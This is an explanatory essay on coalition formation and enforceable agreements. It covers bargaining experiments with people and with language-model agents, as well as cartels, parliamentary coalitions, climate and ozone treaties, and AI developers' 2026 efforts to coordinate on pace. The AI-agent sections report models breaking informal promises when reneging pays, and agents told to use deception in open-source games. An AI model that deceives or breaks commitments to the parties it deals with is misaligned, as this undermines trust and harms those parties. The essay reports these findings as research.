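Under Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure, each proposer must make an offer to everyone still bargaining, and in theory everyone should join one coalition. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared a version of this procedure, in which a proposer whose offer is rejected always leaves, to free bargaining, in which anyone could propose any coalition at any time. Working in groups of four, 80 students in Osaka used the procedure and 172 bargained freely, about half of them with chat.

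The table covers three of the four games. It gives the share of groups that included everyone.

| Worth per head: best group of three | Worth per head: all four | Procedure | Free offers | Free offers with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 63% | 77% | 93% |
| 40 | 50 | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| 53 | 50 | 48% | 52% | 74% |

Free bargaining with chat did significantly better than the procedure in the games in the first and third rows, but not in the second. The procedure gives a large advantage to whoever proposes first, and Chessa and colleagues think people reject the resulting unequal offers. In free bargaining, participants could revise an offer until the others accepted it, but about one in eight of these groups formed no coalition before time ran out.

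The results also fit the worth-per-head condition. Four people together were worth 200 in both the second and third rows, but fewer groups included everyone when three people were worth more per head than all four. The difference was small when people could chat.

In the remaining game, one person added nothing to any coalition. Without chat, only 3 of 44 groups that made free offers included this person, compared with 18 of 40 that used the procedure. Chessa and colleagues explain that proposers who used the procedure didn't want to risk a refusal, which would have forced them out. A rule that forces out proposers who are refused can therefore protect a party with nothing to offer, though it doesn't reliably lead groups to include everyone.

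Nagel, Nash and colleagues tried delegation instead in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012). Participants voted for one another to choose an agent, who divided the points, and the others couldn't refuse the division. According to Shinoda and Funaki, who later used the same ten games, this method got groups to include everyone.

An agent who doesn't need anyone's consent has no reason to leave out a person who adds to the total. But the groups also played repeatedly, so people could stop voting for an agent who took too much. Tremewan and Vanberg note that repetition makes any division possible in theory. The method's success may therefore depend on future elections as well as delegation. Parties that permanently handed power to an agent would lose the protection of those elections.

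### Free riders, commitments and renegotiation

When a coalition benefits outsiders, people have a reason to stay out, and many do. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* compares voluntary contributions with different kinds of agreement. When the rules required members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole, only a few players joined. This result is consistent with the pessimistic models of treaties.

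People also use commitments to improve their own terms. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), the responder, who receives an offer, could commit in advance to rejecting some offers. Such a commitment puts the responder in the position of the proposer in an ultimatum game, who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Responders used this advantage, but they demanded less than the theory predicts and less than proposers usually do. The experiment involved two people and one chance to commit, so it is only indirect evidence about a race among many parties, but it suggests that people would make more moderate demands than the models assume.

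*Too Big to Prevail* predicts that being too strong can hurt a player when coalition members can't commit to a division, and so can demand a new one after the coalition has formed. Its experiment supports the prediction. The players with power 3, 4 and 5 in the earlier example similarly feared what a partner might do next. A strong party that could prove it would keep to the original division should be a more attractive partner. Verifiable commitments might therefore help strong parties into coalitions that now exclude them, possibly at the expense of weaker ones.

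### How far ahead people look

Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, studied agreements that anyone could drop at any moment. Their 72 participants in Vienna played 20 rounds in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide every second, and each person clicked on the division they preferred. Whenever two or more people chose the same division, the group was paid according to it. A round ended after 30 seconds of agreement.

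The table shows the last ten rounds.

| Division of the 12 points | Share of the time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6, 6 and 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal shares for two, nothing for the third | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal shares for all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

Two thirds of the time, one person got nothing, but often not for long. When an equal pair broke up, the outsider and one of the original members usually formed the next pair. In the farsighted models, members of an equal pair refuse an outsider's better offer, but many participants accepted one. However, the experiment paid people every second, so even a brief gain was worth something, whereas in those models only the final outcome counts.

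About 87 percent of offers and 78 percent of acceptances gave the person making them at least as much as the current division. These choices could be short-sighted, but when Tremewan and Vanberg estimated what would follow each division, they found that the choice with the highest immediate payoff was almost always best in the longer run too. The exception was that a person did slightly better over time by taking 10 of the 12 points than by taking 11, because a partner left with only 1 was quick to leave. Looking further ahead would therefore rarely have changed what people did, so the experiment can't show how many steps ahead they look.

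The experiment shows how much the freedom to leave protected outsiders. A round was worth 36 euros to the group, and participants earned 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the first pair to agree on an equal split in every group had been able to bind itself for the whole round, two people would have earned 18 each and the third nothing, for a standard deviation of about 8.5. Binding agreements would not have reduced the group's total earnings in this game, but they would have kept the third person excluded until the round ended rather than only briefly.

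### Would AI systems behave in the same way?

Some of these results depend on how people feel about fairness. In the Vienna experiment, participants who scored higher on agreeableness chose the equal three-way split more often. Those who described themselves as unwilling to take risks chose it in a larger share of all their choices. AI agents may lack these preferences or have them to a different degree.

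More selfish bargainers would not necessarily exclude more people. In Okada and Riedl's game, such bargainers would accept tiny offers, so the proposer could include everyone while giving up almost nothing. The outcome would be efficient but extremely unequal. In the game with 260 points for a pair and 300 for all three, even a purely selfish player has a good reason to refuse a small offer, because that player might make the next proposal. Exclusion in that game doesn't require concern for fairness, so that result is more likely to carry over to AI systems.

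The stakes in these experiments were also small. The students in Tokyo earned about 1,900 yen, or 13 dollars, for a 90-minute session. At such stakes, people lose little by sharing equally or by refusing an offer out of anger. A state or an AI developer bargaining over its own survival might do neither.

People also overlook profitable side deals. Shinoda and Funaki looked for agreements that some coalition could have improved on by splitting its own worth equally among its members. Most of the ones they found had lasted because the two weaker people ignored what they could get as a pair. Software could check every coalition in a three-party game instantly. That might help weaker parties bargain for more, but it would also reveal every opportunity to leave someone out. The rise in exclusion among experienced participants suggests that better bargainers don't necessarily form more inclusive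 agreements.

In most of these experiments, chance decided who was in a weak position. Real parties often already see some of the others as members of their own group. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* describes an experiment that gave participants group identities. When people from the majority could divide money as they wished, they gave less to the person from the minority than to each other. The experiment also found some evidence that minority players had less bargaining power. These players identified less strongly with their group after playing.

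## Experiments with AI agents

Enforceable promises are easy to test with AI agents because experimenters can reward the agents with points and have software carry out their deals. But most experiments with language models involve only two players, so nobody can be left out of a deal. In the few with three or more, either all the players vote on a single agreement or nothing enforces their promises. We therefore know more about whether enforceable promises help AI agents cooperate than about whom these agents would exclude.

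### Trained game-playing agents

Before language models could negotiate, researchers worked with agents that learn a game by playing it repeatedly and adjusting to their scores. In 2020 Edward Hughes and colleagues studied zero-sum games in which some players can team up to gain at the others' expense, but each ally has an incentive to betray its partners. Ordinary learning agents failed to form alliances, but they learned to form them when the game enforced contracts between them.

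Two members of that team later worked with János Kramár to study AI agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Kramár and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents able to make binding contracts about their moves beat agents that could not. When contracts could be broken, agents that broke them gained an advantage over agents that kept them, but this advantage shrank sharply if other agents punished the breach afterwards. Also in 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played Diplomacy at a human level. It made deals in ordinary conversation, with no mechanism to enforce them.

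In 2023 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents sign contracts that transferred rewards between them. They proved that with a rich enough choice of contracts, fully rational agents would always reach the largest total reward. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that the gains from such contracts can be very unequal. Christoffersen, Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues also extended the approach to the video game Minecraft. Language models can negotiate the terms of a contract themselves, but according to Wyse and colleagues, agents in the earlier work bargained only over a single number in a contract whose form was fixed in advance.

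### A trading game with enforceable contracts

Wyse and colleagues tested this with a two-player game on a four-by-four board. The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the green squares at the start and goal. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Together they can score at most 140.

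The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 boards each player can reach the goal alone, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only Red can.

During the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but they can also break these promises. In some versions they could first negotiate an enforceable contract, which took one of three forms:

- A coded step contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and software makes the payments.
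- A plain-language step contract is simply the conversation in which the players agreed. At each turn, another language model reads it and decides whether it covers the step.
- A points contract commits a player to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen 3 each played against a copy of themselves. The table gives averages over all six models. Inequality is 0 if both players score the same and 0.5 if one gets everything, so 0.18 corresponds to a split of 68 to 32.

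| | Joint score, share of maximum | Both reach the goal | Informal promises broken | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0.18 |
| Coded step contract | 89% | 79% | 29% | 0.12 |
| Plain-language step contract | 75% | 57% | 33% | 0.21 |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% | 0.17 |

Only the coded step contract clearly improved the joint score. It didn't make players much more honest about their informal promises, but they needed fewer and made 38 percent fewer than without a contract.

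Models that had done badly without a contract gained the most from having one. The smaller Qwen model broke 94 percent of its informal promises and scored 52 percent of the maximum, but it scored 82 percent with the coded contract. Llama 4 Maverick already scored 97 percent and gained nothing. Enforcement also added little when players could swap chips on the spot instead of relying on a later payment. In that version of the game, the joint score was 81 percent without a contract and 84 percent with the coded one.

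Some promises may have failed because a player ran out of the right chips, so the share of broken promises doesn't show how often models chose to cheat. But broken promises do look strategic on boards where one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs its partner once its own route is secure. Players in this position broke 30 percent of their promises to pay for those squares, compared with 21 percent under the points contract, which could reward them if their partner arrived.

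The plain-language contract failed because the players used poor judgment. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games with this contract, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with the coded one. The model that interpreted the contracts made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. But the contracts covered an average of 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed help with 2. Players then turned down further trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

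### When one side does not need the other

The 40 boards on which only Red can reach the goal alone resemble a negotiation between a strong party and a weak one. Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. The coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to Red's. Both players beat the scores they could have achieved alone in only 6 percent of these games.

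This may not be a mistake. If Red can take a shortest route by itself, it scores 70, half of the joint maximum. An equal split of 140 gives all the gain to Blue, as in Ray's model, where an outside option only sets a minimum on a player's share. But Wyse and colleagues suspect the models missed better deals for Red. Red could have asked Blue to compensate it for some of its steps in return for help, but to value such a deal, it would have had to work out the contract and the new route together.

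The results for points contracts support their suspicion, because points are much easier to compare than squares. On 39 percent of these boards, the points contract gave points to only one player. Red did best when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers, with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

Information also helped the stronger side. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips, positions and best routes, Red was due a net 12.9 points under their points contracts on these boards. When neither could see this, Red was due only 5.1. Technology that proves how badly a party needs a deal can therefore worsen that party's terms, even if it also makes the deal enforceable.

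### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can submit programs that read each other's code instead of signing a contract, as in the theory of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Even with the original names, a party relying on o4-mini would misjudge about one program in eight.

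Copies of the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds. The agents could then inspect their opponent's code and the results before writing new programs, and this process ran for ten generations. Some agents were instructed to maximize their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

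All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used the other side's code most in the first generation. After that, the agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier games, and in the prisoner's dilemma they moved toward simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. Cooperation in these later games therefore came more from repeated play than from programs checking each other.

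Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated which instructions would spread if agents with higher scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the initial mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximize their score always took over. Both games had two players, and the researchers left coalitions of two agents against a third to future work.

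### Three players and one contract

Tewolde and colleagues compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile in four games, including one with three players. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen 3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and tested the models in every combination.

In the contract version, each agent proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted for all the proposals they approved of and then decided whether to accept the winner. In the mediator version, each agent proposed a rule for a mediator that would act for any player who delegated its decision. The table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the agents achieved, averaged over the four games.

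| What the agents could use | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Partners' records, including their earlier partners' behavior | 23% |
| Partners' own records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Without any of these, the newer models almost always defected. This was sensible under their instructions, since each game rewards a selfish player for defecting. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes identified the best action but then made the mistake of choosing at random to "stay unpredictable".

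The agents shared the gains from contracts unequally. On a scale where full cooperation without payments gives each player 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available.

In the three-player game, each player has one point to keep or contribute, and every contribution gives half a point to each of the three. If all contribute, each gets 1.5 points. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the outsider does best with 2, as in the clean-air game. But the two contributors get no more than if nobody contributed, so they have little reason to go ahead without the third. By contrast, a pair in the clean-air game gains by cooperating alone.

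Under about 94 percent of the contracts that agents proposed for this game, a player would have done at least as well by contributing the point as by keeping it, whatever the others did. Language models can therefore write a contract that gives all three players a reason to cooperate. The experiment doesn't show what they would do if two players could profit from a contract between just the two of them.

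### A vote that can leave someone worse off

A search of recent preprints found few experiments from 2026 that combine three or more language models, enforceable agreements and a party that could lose out. The closest was Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). In each game, three copies of one model each represented a different group and were told to get the most for it. One representative chose a plan from a list, and all three voted on it. The result was binding, and if the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

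GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with two versions of each game under each voting rule. Every game included one compromise that would have benefited all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than it would have been under the fallback. When the vote had to be unanimous, 2 of 24 plans passed, and both were compromises.

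Ali then studied why unanimity failed so often, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B and lists of four plans. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The second group voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 by offering the other compromise but got 41. It could make only one offer, so it could not have been holding out for a better deal.

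In the main experiment of 60 games, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would help everyone. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games, although picking at random would have done so in about 30. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered a plan that helped everyone in 31 of 60 games. The count only summarized payoffs that the proposer could already see, so the improvement suggests that its earlier failures came from a lack of skill rather than a strategic choice. But the proposer still failed in the other 29 games, and Ali notes that its choices don't reveal how it reasoned. In both versions, the voters passed every plan that helped all three groups, and the group that would have lost vetoed every other plan.

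The plan that failed in the example also had the largest total, 181. If the groups could make binding payments to one another, they could adopt it and divide the total into 60, 59 and 62, which would leave each group better off than under the plan the second group asked for. The representatives had no way to make such payments, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found this deal.

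Under majority rule, the group that stood to lose could suggest another plan from the list before the final offer, but it couldn't pay one of the others to support that plan. None of these experiments lets any two of three language models sign an enforceable deal without the third, while the third can try to outbid one of them. People could do this in the Tokyo experiment.

### Choosing partners without enforcement

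Some simulations let language models choose their partners but don't enforce the models' promises. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents form teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. In each round, each agent reported whether it preferred another team, and one agent could move. The process ended when no agent preferred to move or after 30 rounds.

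The researchers counted a grouping as Nash-stable if no agent preferred to work alone or join another existing team, whether or not that team would accept it. This test covers only moves by a single agent, so two agents might still gain by leaving together.

Their protocol asked an agent to compare two teams in five steps: list the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would perform, consider the effort of coordinating, and state a preference. With this protocol, 73.2 percent of 400 attempts reached a stable grouping. The rate was 58.4 percent when agents were told only to reason step by step, 41.8 percent when they answered directly, and 28.3 percent when teams were assigned at random. The protocol also raised the share of repeated questions that agents answered consistently from 64 to 86 percent.

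These rates are a poor guide to whether the teams were worth joining. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so an agent that consistently made the same mistake would count toward a stable grouping. Their formula for a team's value averages the team's best score in each skill and subtracts a penalty for coordination. The formula gives every agent between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone and less than 0.2 in any team, based on the agents' reported skills. An agent that followed it would always work alone, yet the agents did form teams.

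*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated coalitions in world politics. Its 13 agents represented parties affected by the 2022 American restrictions on chip exports to China, including both governments, chipmakers, AI developers, the European Union, India and Taiwan. Each agent received a record of what its party had said and done. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B and proposed joint projects to one another over six rounds.

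The agents formed 77 coalitions, and every agent joined at least one. None included both an American and a Chinese party. One group of agents planned a Western supply chain that excluded China, while the Chinese agents planned their own chip funds and shared AI models. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese parties. The agents then agreed on deals over older chips and a category of less powerful chips that both sides could verify, but left out the most advanced chips.

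The parties' preferences don't fully explain the division. In a separate debate, chipmakers and AI developers from both countries favored looser limits but didn't propose joint projects. Le and colleagues conclude that the models treated the boundary as a strong default rather than a fixed limit. That default could easily come from the historical records in their instructions or from their training data. The "committed" coalitions were only proposals that the partners had accepted, so the simulation doesn't show whether enforceable promises would have brought the two sides together.

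In another test, agents representing NVIDIA and Microsoft each named the other as a partner in an American program to give researchers computing power. Both companies contributed to the program, but so did four other firms, and there is no record of a separate deal between the two. The simulation reduced a program with many members to an agreement between two, so its coalitions may be smaller than real ones.

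Agents may keep their promises even when nothing forces them to. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a strategy game in which players with secret goals negotiate in private and can break their alliances at any time. Across more than 1,100 games, people were significantly less reliable partners than language models. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3 percent of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6 percent for the models. But reliability varies widely between models. In the trading game without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises, while the smaller Qwen model broke nearly all of them.

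### What more capable models would change

Newer models are more capable than all the language models in these experiments. Guo and colleagues used models from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the most recent models tested, date from 2025. More capable models would probably overlook fewer compromises and judge better whether a contract covers everything they need, but they would still have the same reasons to defect when nothing enforces cooperation.

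Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition between AI models by starting with equal numbers of each and letting those with higher scores become more common. Without any way to support cooperation, the agents' average gain fell from 7 to 2 percent of what was possible. With contracts it rose from 80 to nearly 100 percent, and with mediators from 70 to 100 percent. Competition therefore made cooperation almost universal when contracts or mediators were available, although these games offered little to gain from a contract that left somebody out.

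When two parties can gain at the expense of a third, greater skill may not protect the third. In the example from Ali, a more skillful proposer that needed all three votes would offer the compromise that gave its group 57. If it needed only two votes, it would still offer the plan that gave its group 77 and left the second group with a loss.

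## Real coalitions that could bind themselves

Firms, political parties and states often have much to lose, unlike the participants in the experiments, and some have found ways to hold one another to an agreement. Their coalitions are messier evidence than the experiments, because nobody knows exactly what each possible coalition would have been worth.

### Cartels with written contracts

Most countries now ban cartels, so members hide their terms. Finland allowed cartels for decades and kept a register of them, which lets economists read the contracts. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2019) studies 898 of these contracts, from manufacturing and other industries.

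In manufacturing, most of these cartels only divided the market, by region or by product. Outside manufacturing, most agreed only on prices. A third type gave each member a quota. Its contracts contained more clauses about how to run the cartel, probably because it is harder for rivals to notice a firm exceeding its quota than one selling in their region.

*Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (2013), an earlier version of the work, identified 18 kinds of clause in the contracts of 109 manufacturing cartels. A third of these clauses dealt with raising profits. The rest dealt with keeping the cartel together by making cheating unattractive, organizing the members or responding to outside threats.

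The contracts were legal, but Hyytinen and colleagues report that the members seem not to have used the courts to enforce them. The firms apparently relied on watching and punishing each other instead. These cartels are therefore a weaker test of binding agreements than their legal status suggests.

The cartels that divided markets often had only two members, and in many of these pairs one firm also supplied the other. The formula for the ten-firm cartel suggests why two firms might be enough. Suppose the same two firms are the only sellers in each of two regions. Each earns 1/9 per region, or 2/9 in total. If each leaves one region to the other, each earns 1/4. But if a third firm also sells in both regions, the same deal lowers each partner's earnings from 1/8 to 1/9. Dividing a market is therefore profitable when the contract covers every seller, and a small market may have only two.

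In a separate 2018 paper, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen estimated that nearly all Finnish manufacturing industries had a cartel by the end of the 1980s. Firms therefore make many agreements when the law permits them. But the register doesn't record how many negotiations failed or which firms turned down an invitation, because agreements that never formed left no contract to file. It also can't show what an industry would have earned if a cartel had included every firm.

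A legal cartel could still waste much of what its members hoped to gain. Lars-Hendrik Röller and Frode Steen studied one in Norway, where all three cement producers belonged to the cartel and kept to its rule, which divided the home market in proportion to capacity. The rule gave each producer a reason to build more capacity to claim a larger share. They ended up with far more cement than Norway needed and exported the surplus at a loss, until they merged in 1968.

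In 2006, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of many cartels, legal and illegal. They found that cheating sometimes ended a cartel, but that new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems. A perfectly enforceable promise would stop the cheating but wouldn't keep newcomers out of the market, and it could make adjustment harder if it bound the members too rigidly.

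### Governing coalitions in parliaments

When no party has a majority in parliament, several parties usually have to cooperate to govern. They often write long coalition agreements, which courts don't enforce. These agreements hold together because a party whose votes the government needs can bring it down. The parties also divide the ministries publicly on the first day, which means that part of the deal needs little trust.

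The majority game predicts that such a coalition will contain no party it could do without. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield counted the cabinets that formed in 12 European countries between 1945 and 1987 when no party had a majority:

| Type of cabinet | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible: loses its majority if any party leaves | 77 | 39% |
| Oversized: has at least one party to spare | 46 | 23% |
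| Minority: its parties have no majority | 73 | 37% |

These figures are old, but minority cabinets remain common. Bonnie Field and Shane Martin, who edited a 2022 book on the subject, put them at about a third of governments in parliamentary democracies. The simple prediction is therefore wrong more than half the time.

Minority cabinets are possible because parties outside the cabinet can still gain something. Kaare Strøm argued in 1990 that opposition parties can influence laws through parliamentary committees, and that governing parties tend to lose votes at the next election. A party may therefore prefer to stay out and trade its support for concessions on particular bills. Such a party is more like the free rider in the clean-air game than the excluded player in the majority game.

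Oversized cabinets, which include more parties than a majority requires, may be a response to weak promises. Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden proposed in 2000 that parties bring in spare partners when they trade support across many bills. If every partner's votes were essential, a party that had already got the law it wanted could block the next one. With a spare partner, the others could still pass it. If this explanation is right, verifiable promises to vote for the whole program would make spare partners unnecessary, and more parties would be left out of government.

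The theory also does badly at predicting who gets the ministries. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found in 1973 that a party's share of the coalition's seats explained roughly 85 percent of the variation in its share of ministries. In 2006 Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted the ministries by importance and still found a close link with seats. The party that leads the negotiations gets nothing close to the large bonus that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts for the proposer.

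Suppose three parties have 45, 35 and 20 seats out of 100. Any two of them have a majority, so all three have the same bargaining power, and most of the models would give them equal prospects. If ministries follow seats, the possible coalitions look like this:

| Coalition | Party with 45 seats | Party with 35 seats | Party with 20 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 35 | 56% | 44% | – |
| 45 and 20 | 69% | – | 31% |
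| 35 and 20 | – | 64% | 36% |

The 35-seat and 20-seat parties each do best by joining the other, so if parties cared only about ministries, the largest one would be left out. William Gamson predicted in 1961 that players who expect such a division would form the winning coalition with the fewest seats. As with the ringleader who had to share equally, a rule for dividing the gains affects who gets invited. Real parties also care about policy. Contrary to the prediction in this example, Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson found in 2001 that coalitions are more likely to form if they include the largest party.

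The value these coalitions lose is hard to estimate because nobody can add up what a government is worth to everyone it affects. Delay is easier to see. After the June 2010 election, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government, while the old cabinet carried on with limited powers.

Parties also have lasting reputations, which many AI agents lack. Voters and rivals will still recognize a party at the next election, so breaking its word may hurt it years later. A machine-checked promise doesn't depend on such a reputation, but it is less flexible. A party can reopen a coalition agreement when a war or a recession makes it absurd, and its partners may accept this. Software would allow the same only if someone had written the exception in advance or the signatories could agree to change the terms.

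### A treaty with penalties for outsiders and one without

No court can force a state to join or remain in a treaty, but the treaty's members can put pressure on states that stay out by restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this. From 1990 its members stopped importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting to them too. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the treaty's limits anyway.

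The treaty's commitments were also conditional. They took effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore ran little risk of cutting back alone.

China and India stayed out at first. In 1990, rich members agreed to set up a fund that would pay poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, which is about as close to a grand coalition as international politics gets. Countries have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals.

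The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade ban, which removed the advantage that outsiders have in the theory. But the problem was also unusually easy. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they soon had substitutes to sell. The American government estimated that the United States would gain by cutting back even if nobody else did. Nobody knows how many countries would have joined without the ban.

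The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required far more of its members. Industrialized countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The treaty imposed nothing on countries that stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified it. Developing countries, including China, joined without limits on their emissions.

Kyoto required a country that missed its target to make up the difference in the next period, plus an extra 30 percent. But a country could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. A penalty that applies only to members gives a country that expects to miss its target another reason to stay out, so enforcing such a penalty better can shrink a coalition.

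Most countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, some by buying emission permits from others. But global carbon dioxide emissions were still about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. A coalition can keep all its commitments and still achieve little if the largest polluters haven't made any.

William Nordhaus compared the two approaches in a simulation in 2015. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable climate agreements did very little. With a modest tariff on everything outsiders sold to members, a large group of countries joined and cut emissions substantially. Unlike the clean-air game, the tariff gives members a punishment that costs them little. A coalition could also use it to force others into an agreement they don't want, since it would work equally well for a bad goal.

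### AI developers who want to slow down together

In 2026 the companies that build the most advanced AI systems faced a similar problem. Many of their employees thought progress might soon become too fast to control, but no company wanted to slow down while its rivals went ahead.

In July, AI staff published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported its launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signatories wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

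The list included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and that companies should start designing it before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. But employees can't commit their employers, so the statement showed what many people wanted without binding any company.

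Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay. The four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within nine hours on one Saturday, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

A week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint uses the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

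The lawsuit raises the same difficulty as the ten-firm cartel, whose customers lost more than its members gained. The case for a slowdown is that it would make everyone safer, including customers, but the companies might also welcome less competition. An outsider can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation.

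While this remains unsettled, better technology for making promises would not help the companies much. American courts don't enforce contracts that violate antitrust law. Software could enforce such a contract without a court, but the signed code would be strong evidence against everyone who signed it.

### The accord and the November proposal

At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

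Companies that disagree sharply about safety joined the accord, but it relied on them to police themselves and didn't require anyone to slow down. Barrett's result that many parties will sign a treaty if signing changes little applies here. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. A law would prevent domestic free riding, because American companies couldn't refuse to join. Competitors also wouldn't need a private agreement. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful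 AI first.

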